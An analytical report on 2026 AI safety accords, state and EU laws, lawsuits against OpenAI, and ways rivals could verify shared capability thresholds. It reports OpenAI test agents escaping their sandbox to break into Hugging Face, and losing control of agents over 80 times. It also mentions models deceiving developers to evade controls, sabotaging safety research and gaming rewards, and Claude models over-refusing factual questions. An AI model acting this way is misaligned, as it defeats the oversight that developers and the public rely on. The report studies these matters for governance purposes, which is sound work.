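On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed another text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Washington and Paris texts. Microsoft signed only the Paris text, while Google and Meta signed only the Washington one. Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call.

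The Paris signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which the accord's four layers do not require. They also promised outside testing, but only "where appropriate", and they set no deadlines or common risk limits. Signing the Paris text as well as the accord would give a company more to report but no more reason to slow down.

Amodei tried to bring the pace of development back into the discussion that month with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay gave only an outline of a possible American law, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. A law could solve the problem that had left the second step of his September plan to future negotiations, because it would apply the same limit to every company it covered, whether or not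 they trusted one another.

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then, as it had promised. Amodei described other actions as first steps towards following the framework voluntarily, which the company hoped to "formalize over time". He also said the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. That reads the accord generously, since it calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but not for one with ongoing, employee-like access.

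The essay also makes Anthropic's June offer harder to interpret. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. In June, Anthropic had thought the world would be better off with the option of a temporary pause. The two positions are compatible if a short pause that everyone can verify differs from simply stopping. But a rival that had taken the June offer seriously would want Anthropic to say whether it still stood.

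Amodei's case for acting alone is that good practices spread without any agreement. When recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He wrote that after a few had done so, other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of a strategy that also helps Anthropic recruit, but OpenAI's quick promise to follow Anthropic on embedded evaluators fits the pattern. It is less clear that this could spread a slowdown, because going slower risks losing the staff and customers that a safety practice can attract.

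### Dates in December

The accord began with no deadlines. The White House's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On December 3, it met the six companies and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

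| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

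These are the most precise promises in the sequence. Unlike the promises of September 12, they can be tested with a question. On January 1, a journalist will be able to ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal to answer will be informative.

All of the pledges remain voluntary, and the list is still easy to satisfy. Companies have to hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. A company could sign a contract on December 31, show the auditor nothing for months and still meet the deadline. The auditor may also be hired a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. Those standards will be internal, so the six companies could adopt six different ones. Under the White House wording in CNA (2026), companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting by the end of January.

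### What the text gained and lost

Amodei's September plan and the signed accord address some of the same issues, so comparing them shows what changed.

| | Amodei's plan, September 12 | Accord, September 29 | Milestones, December 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors | Ongoing, employee-like access | An auditor or evaluator, with access left open | Hired by December 31 |
| Common standards | Agreed among companies in democracies | Regular meetings to develop them | Only each company's own minimum standards |
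| Limit on pace | Yes, but with no rate | None | None |
| Agreements with other countries | Yes, through governments | None | None |

Unlike the September understanding, the accord included Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had played down the dangers. They probably joined because the text left out limits set by rivals or regulators. It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely.

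The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a post in which Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" and praised its internal controls and multiple layers of audits. He also described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards. He may therefore object less to common standards than to a new regulator that would enforce them. But Meta's commitments under the accord so far concern its own controls, and the common standards are left to future meetings.

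The duties in the accord also do not depend on what rivals do. Under Anthropic's June offer, one company's refusal to slow down would have released Anthropic from slowing down too. If one signatory to the accord is careless, the other five must still keep their auditors. This makes the accord more durable than a conditional promise, though partly because it requires much less.

The accord dropped any limit on pace, so a company could keep every promise in it while training larger models faster than ever. Pace still depends on the informal understanding of September 12 and on each company's own decisions. Altman said on the day of the accord that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

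The signed text could strengthen or weaken that understanding. Amodei told reporters at the White House that the accord was only "a start", and its regular meetings could give the companies somewhere to negotiate a real limit. Sacks declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety, which Basu read as treating the job as done. If enough people agree with Sacks, the accord may relieve the pressure that led the companies to promise a slowdown. Gibbons and colleagues found a similar danger in business contracts, where a mediocre formal arrangement can displace a better informal one. The December milestones fit Sacks' view more closely, since they add detail to the four layers but nothing on pace.

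Some outside experts thought the accord struck a reasonable balance. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, said it left room for innovation, including in safety. Robin Jia, also at the university, doubted that anyone should trust self-policing so much after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

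Gomez, responding to Amodei's September essay, argued instead that a few commercially aligned companies in one country should not write the rules for everyone. A stricter text would not satisfy him if the same companies drafted it. The accord's plan for regular meetings among its signatories also gives outsiders no role. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the coordination needed for a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggested that governments could instead restrict AI companies' access to the electricity and water that data centers need, which would limit the pace of development without requiring rivals to agree.

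## Who can hold a company to its commitment?

If one of the six companies that signed the White House accord never hired its auditor, the other five could complain but would have no grounds to sue. But laws can give a voluntary promise legal force. Legislators can pass laws that penalize a company for departing from its own published rules, and older laws against deceiving customers and investors also cover statements about safety. Under most of these laws, only certain people can bring a case, and they must prove specific facts.

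### Statutes that enforce a company's own rules

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large developers to have a framework that covers ten subjects, including safeguards and the use of outside assessors. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. A company can defend such a statement by showing that it was reasonable and made in good faith, but the duty to comply with the framework has no such exception.

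Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties. A rival or a watchdog that spots a breach can report it and hope.

| Law | Main companies covered | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
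| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same revenue threshold | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with fines for these models since August 2026 | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York could go further than California because a new office in its financial services department may write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds duties from 2027 and independent audits from 2028.

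The EU's AI Act directly requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents. A company can sign the voluntary code of practice to show how it meets these duties, and a company that doesn't sign must show this some other way. Breaking a promise in the code is therefore evidence of breaking the Act, for which the company can be fined. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, which might cost its developer more than any fine.

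A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California and $1.5 billion in the EU. A penalty is enough to deter a violation only if it matches what the company would gain from it. California's $1 million maximum is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that must publish a framework there.

Earlier versions of the American laws set larger fines. California reduced its maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. A California Assembly committee recorded that legislators also dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to meet objections. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes similar cuts in New York, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These laws made the companies' promises binding, but a large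 developer could easily pay the fines.

These state laws may also not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI rules days before New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order alone cannot repeal state laws, but Congress could override them.

### California and OpenAI

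The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in the law's second month. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the company's framework then required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

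OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it judged that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had backed SB 53, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

Because the framework was public, a small group with no access to OpenAI could make a specific accusation. But OpenAI had written the text, chosen the tests and supplied the interpretation. A court could reject that interpretation only if the attorney general brought a case, and his office would not say whether it was investigating.

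The Hugging Face break-in in July exposed a different gap. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had no duty to report it to the state. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. KQED reads the law as exempting safety tests like OpenAI's. The exemption looks narrower, since it covers only tests designed to provoke such deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking skill.

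On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the break-in and other incidents, but under laws older than SB 53. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and its caption does not list SB 53.

California's suit against OpenAI relies more on the company's general assurances than on its thresholds. The state argues that OpenAI repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, that these statements were misleading, and that the company broke "its own internal policies". The nuisance claim doesn't require a promise, since the state argues there that the danger to outsiders outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

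California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents against each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. An order to change its practices could matter more than the money, because a judge could then enforce what had previously been only company policy.

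OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

Even a regulator with legal powers can struggle to find out what happened inside a company. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told California it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that the state accuses the company of stonewalling requests for details.

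California may have a stronger tool available. When the state cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, its attorney general signed a binding agreement with the company that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a POLITICO report. Unlike the accord, this agreement is with a party that has the power to enforce it.

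### Customers and shareholders who relied on a promise

Laws against deceptive business practices can apply to any company that makes a false claim to the public, whether or not it has published a framework. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's argument that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies to account.

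States can also take developers to court. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). TokenFeed, a less established outlet, reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of giving safety 1% to 2% of its computing power after promising 20% (*Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well*). If that report is accurate, it shows why lawyers might advise against putting numbers in a pledge.

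These consumer protection laws cover spoken claims as well as written ones. If an executive announced a slowdown that the company did not intend to carry out, a regulator might have a case. It would have a weak case over Altman's promise that OpenAI would go slower than it otherwise could, because that promise is so hard to check. A private understanding between two executives deceives no customers, so a consumer regulator would have no grounds to act on it.

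Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave many more people a financial reason to read its safety statements closely. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus contained a materially false statement or left out something needed to make it accurate. They do not have to prove that Anthropic meant to mislead them. This rule covers Anthropic's statement to investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. But investors can recover money only if they have lost some, and the law measures the loss from a price no higher than the offering price.

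For statements made after the offering, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness. Companies also get some protection for predictions that come with meaningful warnings, though not in an initial offering. Courts often dismiss general claims such as "we take safety seriously" because no reasonable investor would rely on them. A false statement that the company tests every model in a particular way before release is much riskier.

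Shareholders can't be relied on to hold a company to a safety threshold. They can sue over a misleading promise, but they may prefer that the company break its promise if doing so is profitable and keeping it would lose sales.

### Directors and employees

A board can stop a release without going to court if it knows about the problem and is willing to act. It could enforce an unwritten understanding as easily as a written rule, only if the chief executive had told the board about it. Written rules and regular reports leave a record that shareholders can use if directors ignore repeated warnings.

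Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue if directors fail to do this. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so Anthropic's listing made it much easier for its shareholders to sue. OpenAI's board also answers to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to MLex, they told the board that OpenAI's charitable mission requires safe deployment and that they would enforce this.

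Employees are often the first to know about a breach. SB 53 bars a company from punishing certain employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

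A written framework makes SB 53's whistleblower protection easier to use, because an employee can compare what the company did with what it published. If the company has only broken an informal understanding to slow down, it has not violated SB 53, and the employee has to show that the danger itself is severe.

The protection is also narrow. It covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks, but not contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or rivals. New York's final law has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

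### Rivals and the public

If a company broke a shared threshold, a rival that had kept to it would have the strongest grievance but some of the weakest legal tools. The rival cannot sue under SB 53. It could sue for false advertising if the other company's untrue safety claims had cost it sales, but a promise is not false merely because the company that made it later changed its mind.

Elon Musk has tried several of these routes against OpenAI, though over its founding promises rather than a safety threshold. His *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2024) alleged, among other claims, false advertising, unfair competition, and breach of both an express contract and an "implied-in-fact" contract, which a court infers from how people behaved. An implied contract is about as close as the law comes to enforcing an unwritten understanding. A rival would still have to show that both companies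 meant to bind themselves to reasonably definite terms, and a post saying "Dario is right" would hardly show that. In practice, a rival's main response to a broken commitment would be to stop holding back too.

Members of the public have more ways to complain about a company than to win a case against it. In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to order Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to change their practices, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The attorney general can sue under that law on the public's behalf, but private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property, which is difficult when the complaint is about a disaster that has not happened.

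Watchdogs can also face legal trouble. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's Nathan Calvin and the Midas Project for their communications with lawmakers, former employees and others. Calvin called this intimidation, while OpenAI said it was gathering evidence for its case against Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

### Do penalties make companies promise less?

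If a company can be punished for breaking its own rules, its lawyers have a reason to write fewer or vaguer ones. A developer with a strict framework could then face more legal risk than a careless rival that promised little.

The timing of some changes fits this worry. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

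But companies were loosening their frameworks before California passed the law. OpenAI added its exception for when competitors are careless in April 2025, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard that May. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it blamed competition and added reporting duties at the same time, which would be odd for a company mainly afraid of liability. If a $1 million fine barely deters a company from breaking a rule, it is unlikely to be the main reason for rewriting one, although lawsuits by investors could be a stronger motive.

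The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is better evidence that vague wording is useful to a company facing liability. OpenAI wrote the disputed wording before the law made breaking the framework punishable by a fine. Once a fine was possible, OpenAI clarified the wording in the model's safety report, and the clarified version required less than the Midas Project's reading did.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A false statement about either document could still be illegal, but the law requires a company to comply only with the framework it adopts to satisfy the law. Anthropic could therefore keep more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, though outsiders have less power to enforce them.

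Supporters of regulation can reply that a legal minimum stops companies from promising nothing, but SB 53 does this only in part. A company must address all ten subjects, but Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The EU sets a firmer minimum because its duties apply whatever a company promises. Public nuisance law also gives companies less reason to avoid making promises, because a company could be liable for dangerous testing even if it had promised nothing about testing. None of these laws yet sets a capability level at which every developer must stop, so a company can still reduce its legal risk by setting its own threshold higher.

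## How can rivals tell whether a shared threshold has been respected?

Suppose the companies that signed the White House accord had also agreed to stop once their models reached a certain level of skill in cyberattacks. To check on one another, they would need a common definition of that level, a common way to measure it, and access to one another's models and training runs. A written protocol can supply the definition. It can also name a test and commit the companies to giving access, but somebody still has to build a test that works, and each company has to actually give the checkers access.

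### Definitions that do not match

Existing frameworks do not share even a definition. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three companies.

| Company | What the threshold measures | What crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High" level) | What the model can do | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of software flaws |
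| Google DeepMind | Expected harm | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | Nothing | No threshold |

OpenAI can tell whether a model has crossed its threshold by testing the model. Google also has to estimate who would use the model, how often they would attack and how much damage they would do. Suppose a model can break into a company's network from start to finish, but only a hundred vetted security firms have access to it. The model has crossed OpenAI's threshold but may not have crossed Google's, because those firms are unlikely to attack anyone. A rival that hears only "our model is below our threshold" therefore learns little unless it knows which kind of threshold the company means.

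Two models from April 2026 illustrate this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 tries, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed its model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross, but it was still cautious. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. Rivals could see that caution, but they had no published rule for judging whether to expect it next time.

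Frameworks across the wider industry are no more uniform. METR counted the common elements of twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, before Anthropic dropped its cyber category.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or outside accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
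| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

The bottom row should worry a rival most, because a model can look weak when its testers gave it poor tools or too little time, and five of the twelve frameworks contained no commitment to avoid this. The frameworks also cover different dangers. In METR's comparison, only six of the twelve list automated AI research.

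### Converting thresholds into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to express different cyber thresholds in one unit. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a success causes. The danger a model adds is the total with the model minus the total without it.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
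|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10,000 | 2% | $5 million | $1 billion |
| With the model open to the public | 15,000 | 4% | $5 million | $3 billion |

The model adds $2 billion of harm a year. The next step is to multiply that figure by a factor for how widely the company releases the model, which is 1 for public access. If vetting customers cut the harm to 5% of the public-access level, the model would add $100 million a year. The factor for downloadable weights could be above 1, because anyone can copy them and strip out the safeguards. If "severe scale" meant $1 billion a year, the model would exceed Google's threshold with public access but not with vetted access. It would exceed OpenAI's threshold in both cases.

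An inspector would therefore have to check how well the vetting works as well as how capable the model is. The dollar figures are much too uncertain to serve as a limit. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year, so a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to stay under $1 billion. But they chose most of the inputs themselves, they set the benefits of AI for defenders at zero, and their starting figure for worldwide cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

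The method also covers only the risk of people misusing a model. It rates purely internal use as the safest option, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, with no outside attacker.

### What testers can measure so far

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that does not depend on the dollar estimates. A model would cross it by completing the institute's whole simulated attack at least some of the time. Every company would use the same software setup and the same limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. The limit matters because models succeed more often with more tokens, and the institute has found no level at which the gains stop. No model had completed the attack before 2026, so completing it at all marks a real change, and companies would find this threshold harder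 to dispute than a success rate of, say, 5%.

Companies would also have to agree on the number of tries. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 tries, and a 92% chance in 50. The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to keep a lucky success from counting. But with the type of interval it uses, a single success always meets this requirement. Results can also change between evaluations. The institute first reported that Mythos Preview had completed 3 of 10 attempts, and later reported 6 of 10.

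In biology, by contrast, the three companies word their lower thresholds fairly similarly, but nobody has a good enough test for them. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers cannot compare their estimates with real cases. Models already beat experts on a written test of practical virology, by about 52% to 22%, but attackers face other obstacles besides knowledge. The most relevant evidence comes from trials that measure how much a model helps people plan the whole process, and only Anthropic has run them. Participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The next model seemed slightly less helpful, but the trials were small, so these differences may be noise. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a biological threshold would need but do not set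 one.

Thresholds for automated AI research are based on how fast models improve. Anthropic's threshold, as worded in April 2026, was a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which would add 12 months of progress over a year. OpenAI's is a fivefold increase in the rate, sustained for "several months". If that means three months, it also adds 12 months of progress, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12. Anterola and colleagues propose the fivefold rate, sustained for at least three months, as a minimum that all three companies have in effect accepted.

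A test of the rule on Mythos Preview used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose from 145 for Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast as before, well below the rule's limit.

A company could progress at four times the old rate for years without crossing this limit. The two companies' thresholds are equivalent only in the total extra progress they require. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. That is far below a fivefold rate, but over a year it amounts to nearly 11 months of extra progress, close to what Anthropic's doubling rule required.

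When a company is close to a threshold, small differences in measurement can decide whether it is judged to have crossed it. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate in the private version of the report was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's range for the growth in scores was 1.5 to 2.8, so the evidence could not show whether Anthropic had reached two. Other measures are even less precise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of how long a task Claude Opus 4.6 could complete ranged from 5 to 66 hours. With results this uncertain, a protocol's rule for inconclusive tests could determine whether a company is judged to have crossed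 the threshold.

### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which companies already measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is another way of expressing the same measurement.

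In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports that the loss of the company's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a limit based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a stated milestone.

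His counterpart at Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the effort, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for good results. This can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese account of the post.

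| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the number once it became a target. They might rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

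Pachocki conceded that loss misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Each company measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). OpenAI measured loss on its internal code, which no rival can see. If the companies shared a test text, one of them could train on it and improve its score without improving its model. A neutral evaluator could test every company's models on a secret text, but it would need access to the models before release.

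Kaplan prefers a combination of measures: capability scores after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and embedded evaluators. He would also have companies wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor. This combination would be harder to cheat than a single number, but companies would have more to argue about when the measures disagreed.

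### Testing each other's models

Companies can test a rival's model directly if the rival agrees. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

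The exercise showed that direct competitors can cooperate on testing. But the companies tested how models behaved, not whether they had crossed a capability threshold, and they tested only models that customers could already use. They did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few weeks before the results came out. Neither company saw the other's training runs or unreleased models, so a secret breach would have gone unnoticed.

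A government can test rival companies' models without revealing either company's secrets to the other. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to their major new models before and after release. The UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the same simulated network, so its results are the closest thing to a common measurement for a shared cyber threshold.

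This kind of testing still depends on the developer handing over the model, which the company may already have used internally for months. A threshold for automated AI research concerns that period of internal use, when an unreleased model may be helping to build the next one.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, the first step of Amodei's September plan, could cover more of that period. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in October 2026. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

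- **Narrow reviews.** Evaluators investigate a specific question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report on these terms.
- **Wider information.** Evaluators can publish without permission. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge publicly.
- **Employee-like access.** METR has similar publication rights, and Anthropic cannot veto its findings on risks, incidents or practices.

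METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture (its design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. This makes a shared threshold harder to check, because rivals would want the same trusted evaluator in every company, but each company has reason to tell such an evaluator less.

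thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also announced some form of embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which critics see as a threat to independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, but a company that disliked its findings could invite someone else next time. A shared protocol could prevent this by letting the other signatories, or a body they set up together, choose the evaluator.

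Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell replies that big banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice. He expects that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with documents and would leave some things unreviewed. They could probably notice a large training run, since many employees would have to know about it, but they could more easily miss a small team using a new model in a way the company had promised to avoid.

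A separate METR study of Anthropic shows that a published report can omit much of the evidence inspectors saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers, but it had the right to redact anything that was not public, a broader right than it has over the embedded team. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

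His argument applies to any inspection among competitors, because the evidence that would reassure a rival may also help it compete. One solution is to give rivals only a verdict, such as whether a company has crossed the threshold. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluator, and the protocol would have to prevent the company from redacting the verdict.

### Counting chips

Inspectors could also watch the hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a few suppliers. Sales records, power use, cloud accounts or devices that log what chips are doing could reveal a large training run even if the developer said nothing. This approach appeals to those who want to check on a company or country that would never let an evaluator in.

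The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold at which California's law begins to apply. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and not only from more computing, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. METR also found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

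A fixed limit on computing would weaken every year as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 10^25. Anthropic has recommended lowering the legal threshold to 10^25, though it expects the change to affect its own models more than most rivals'.

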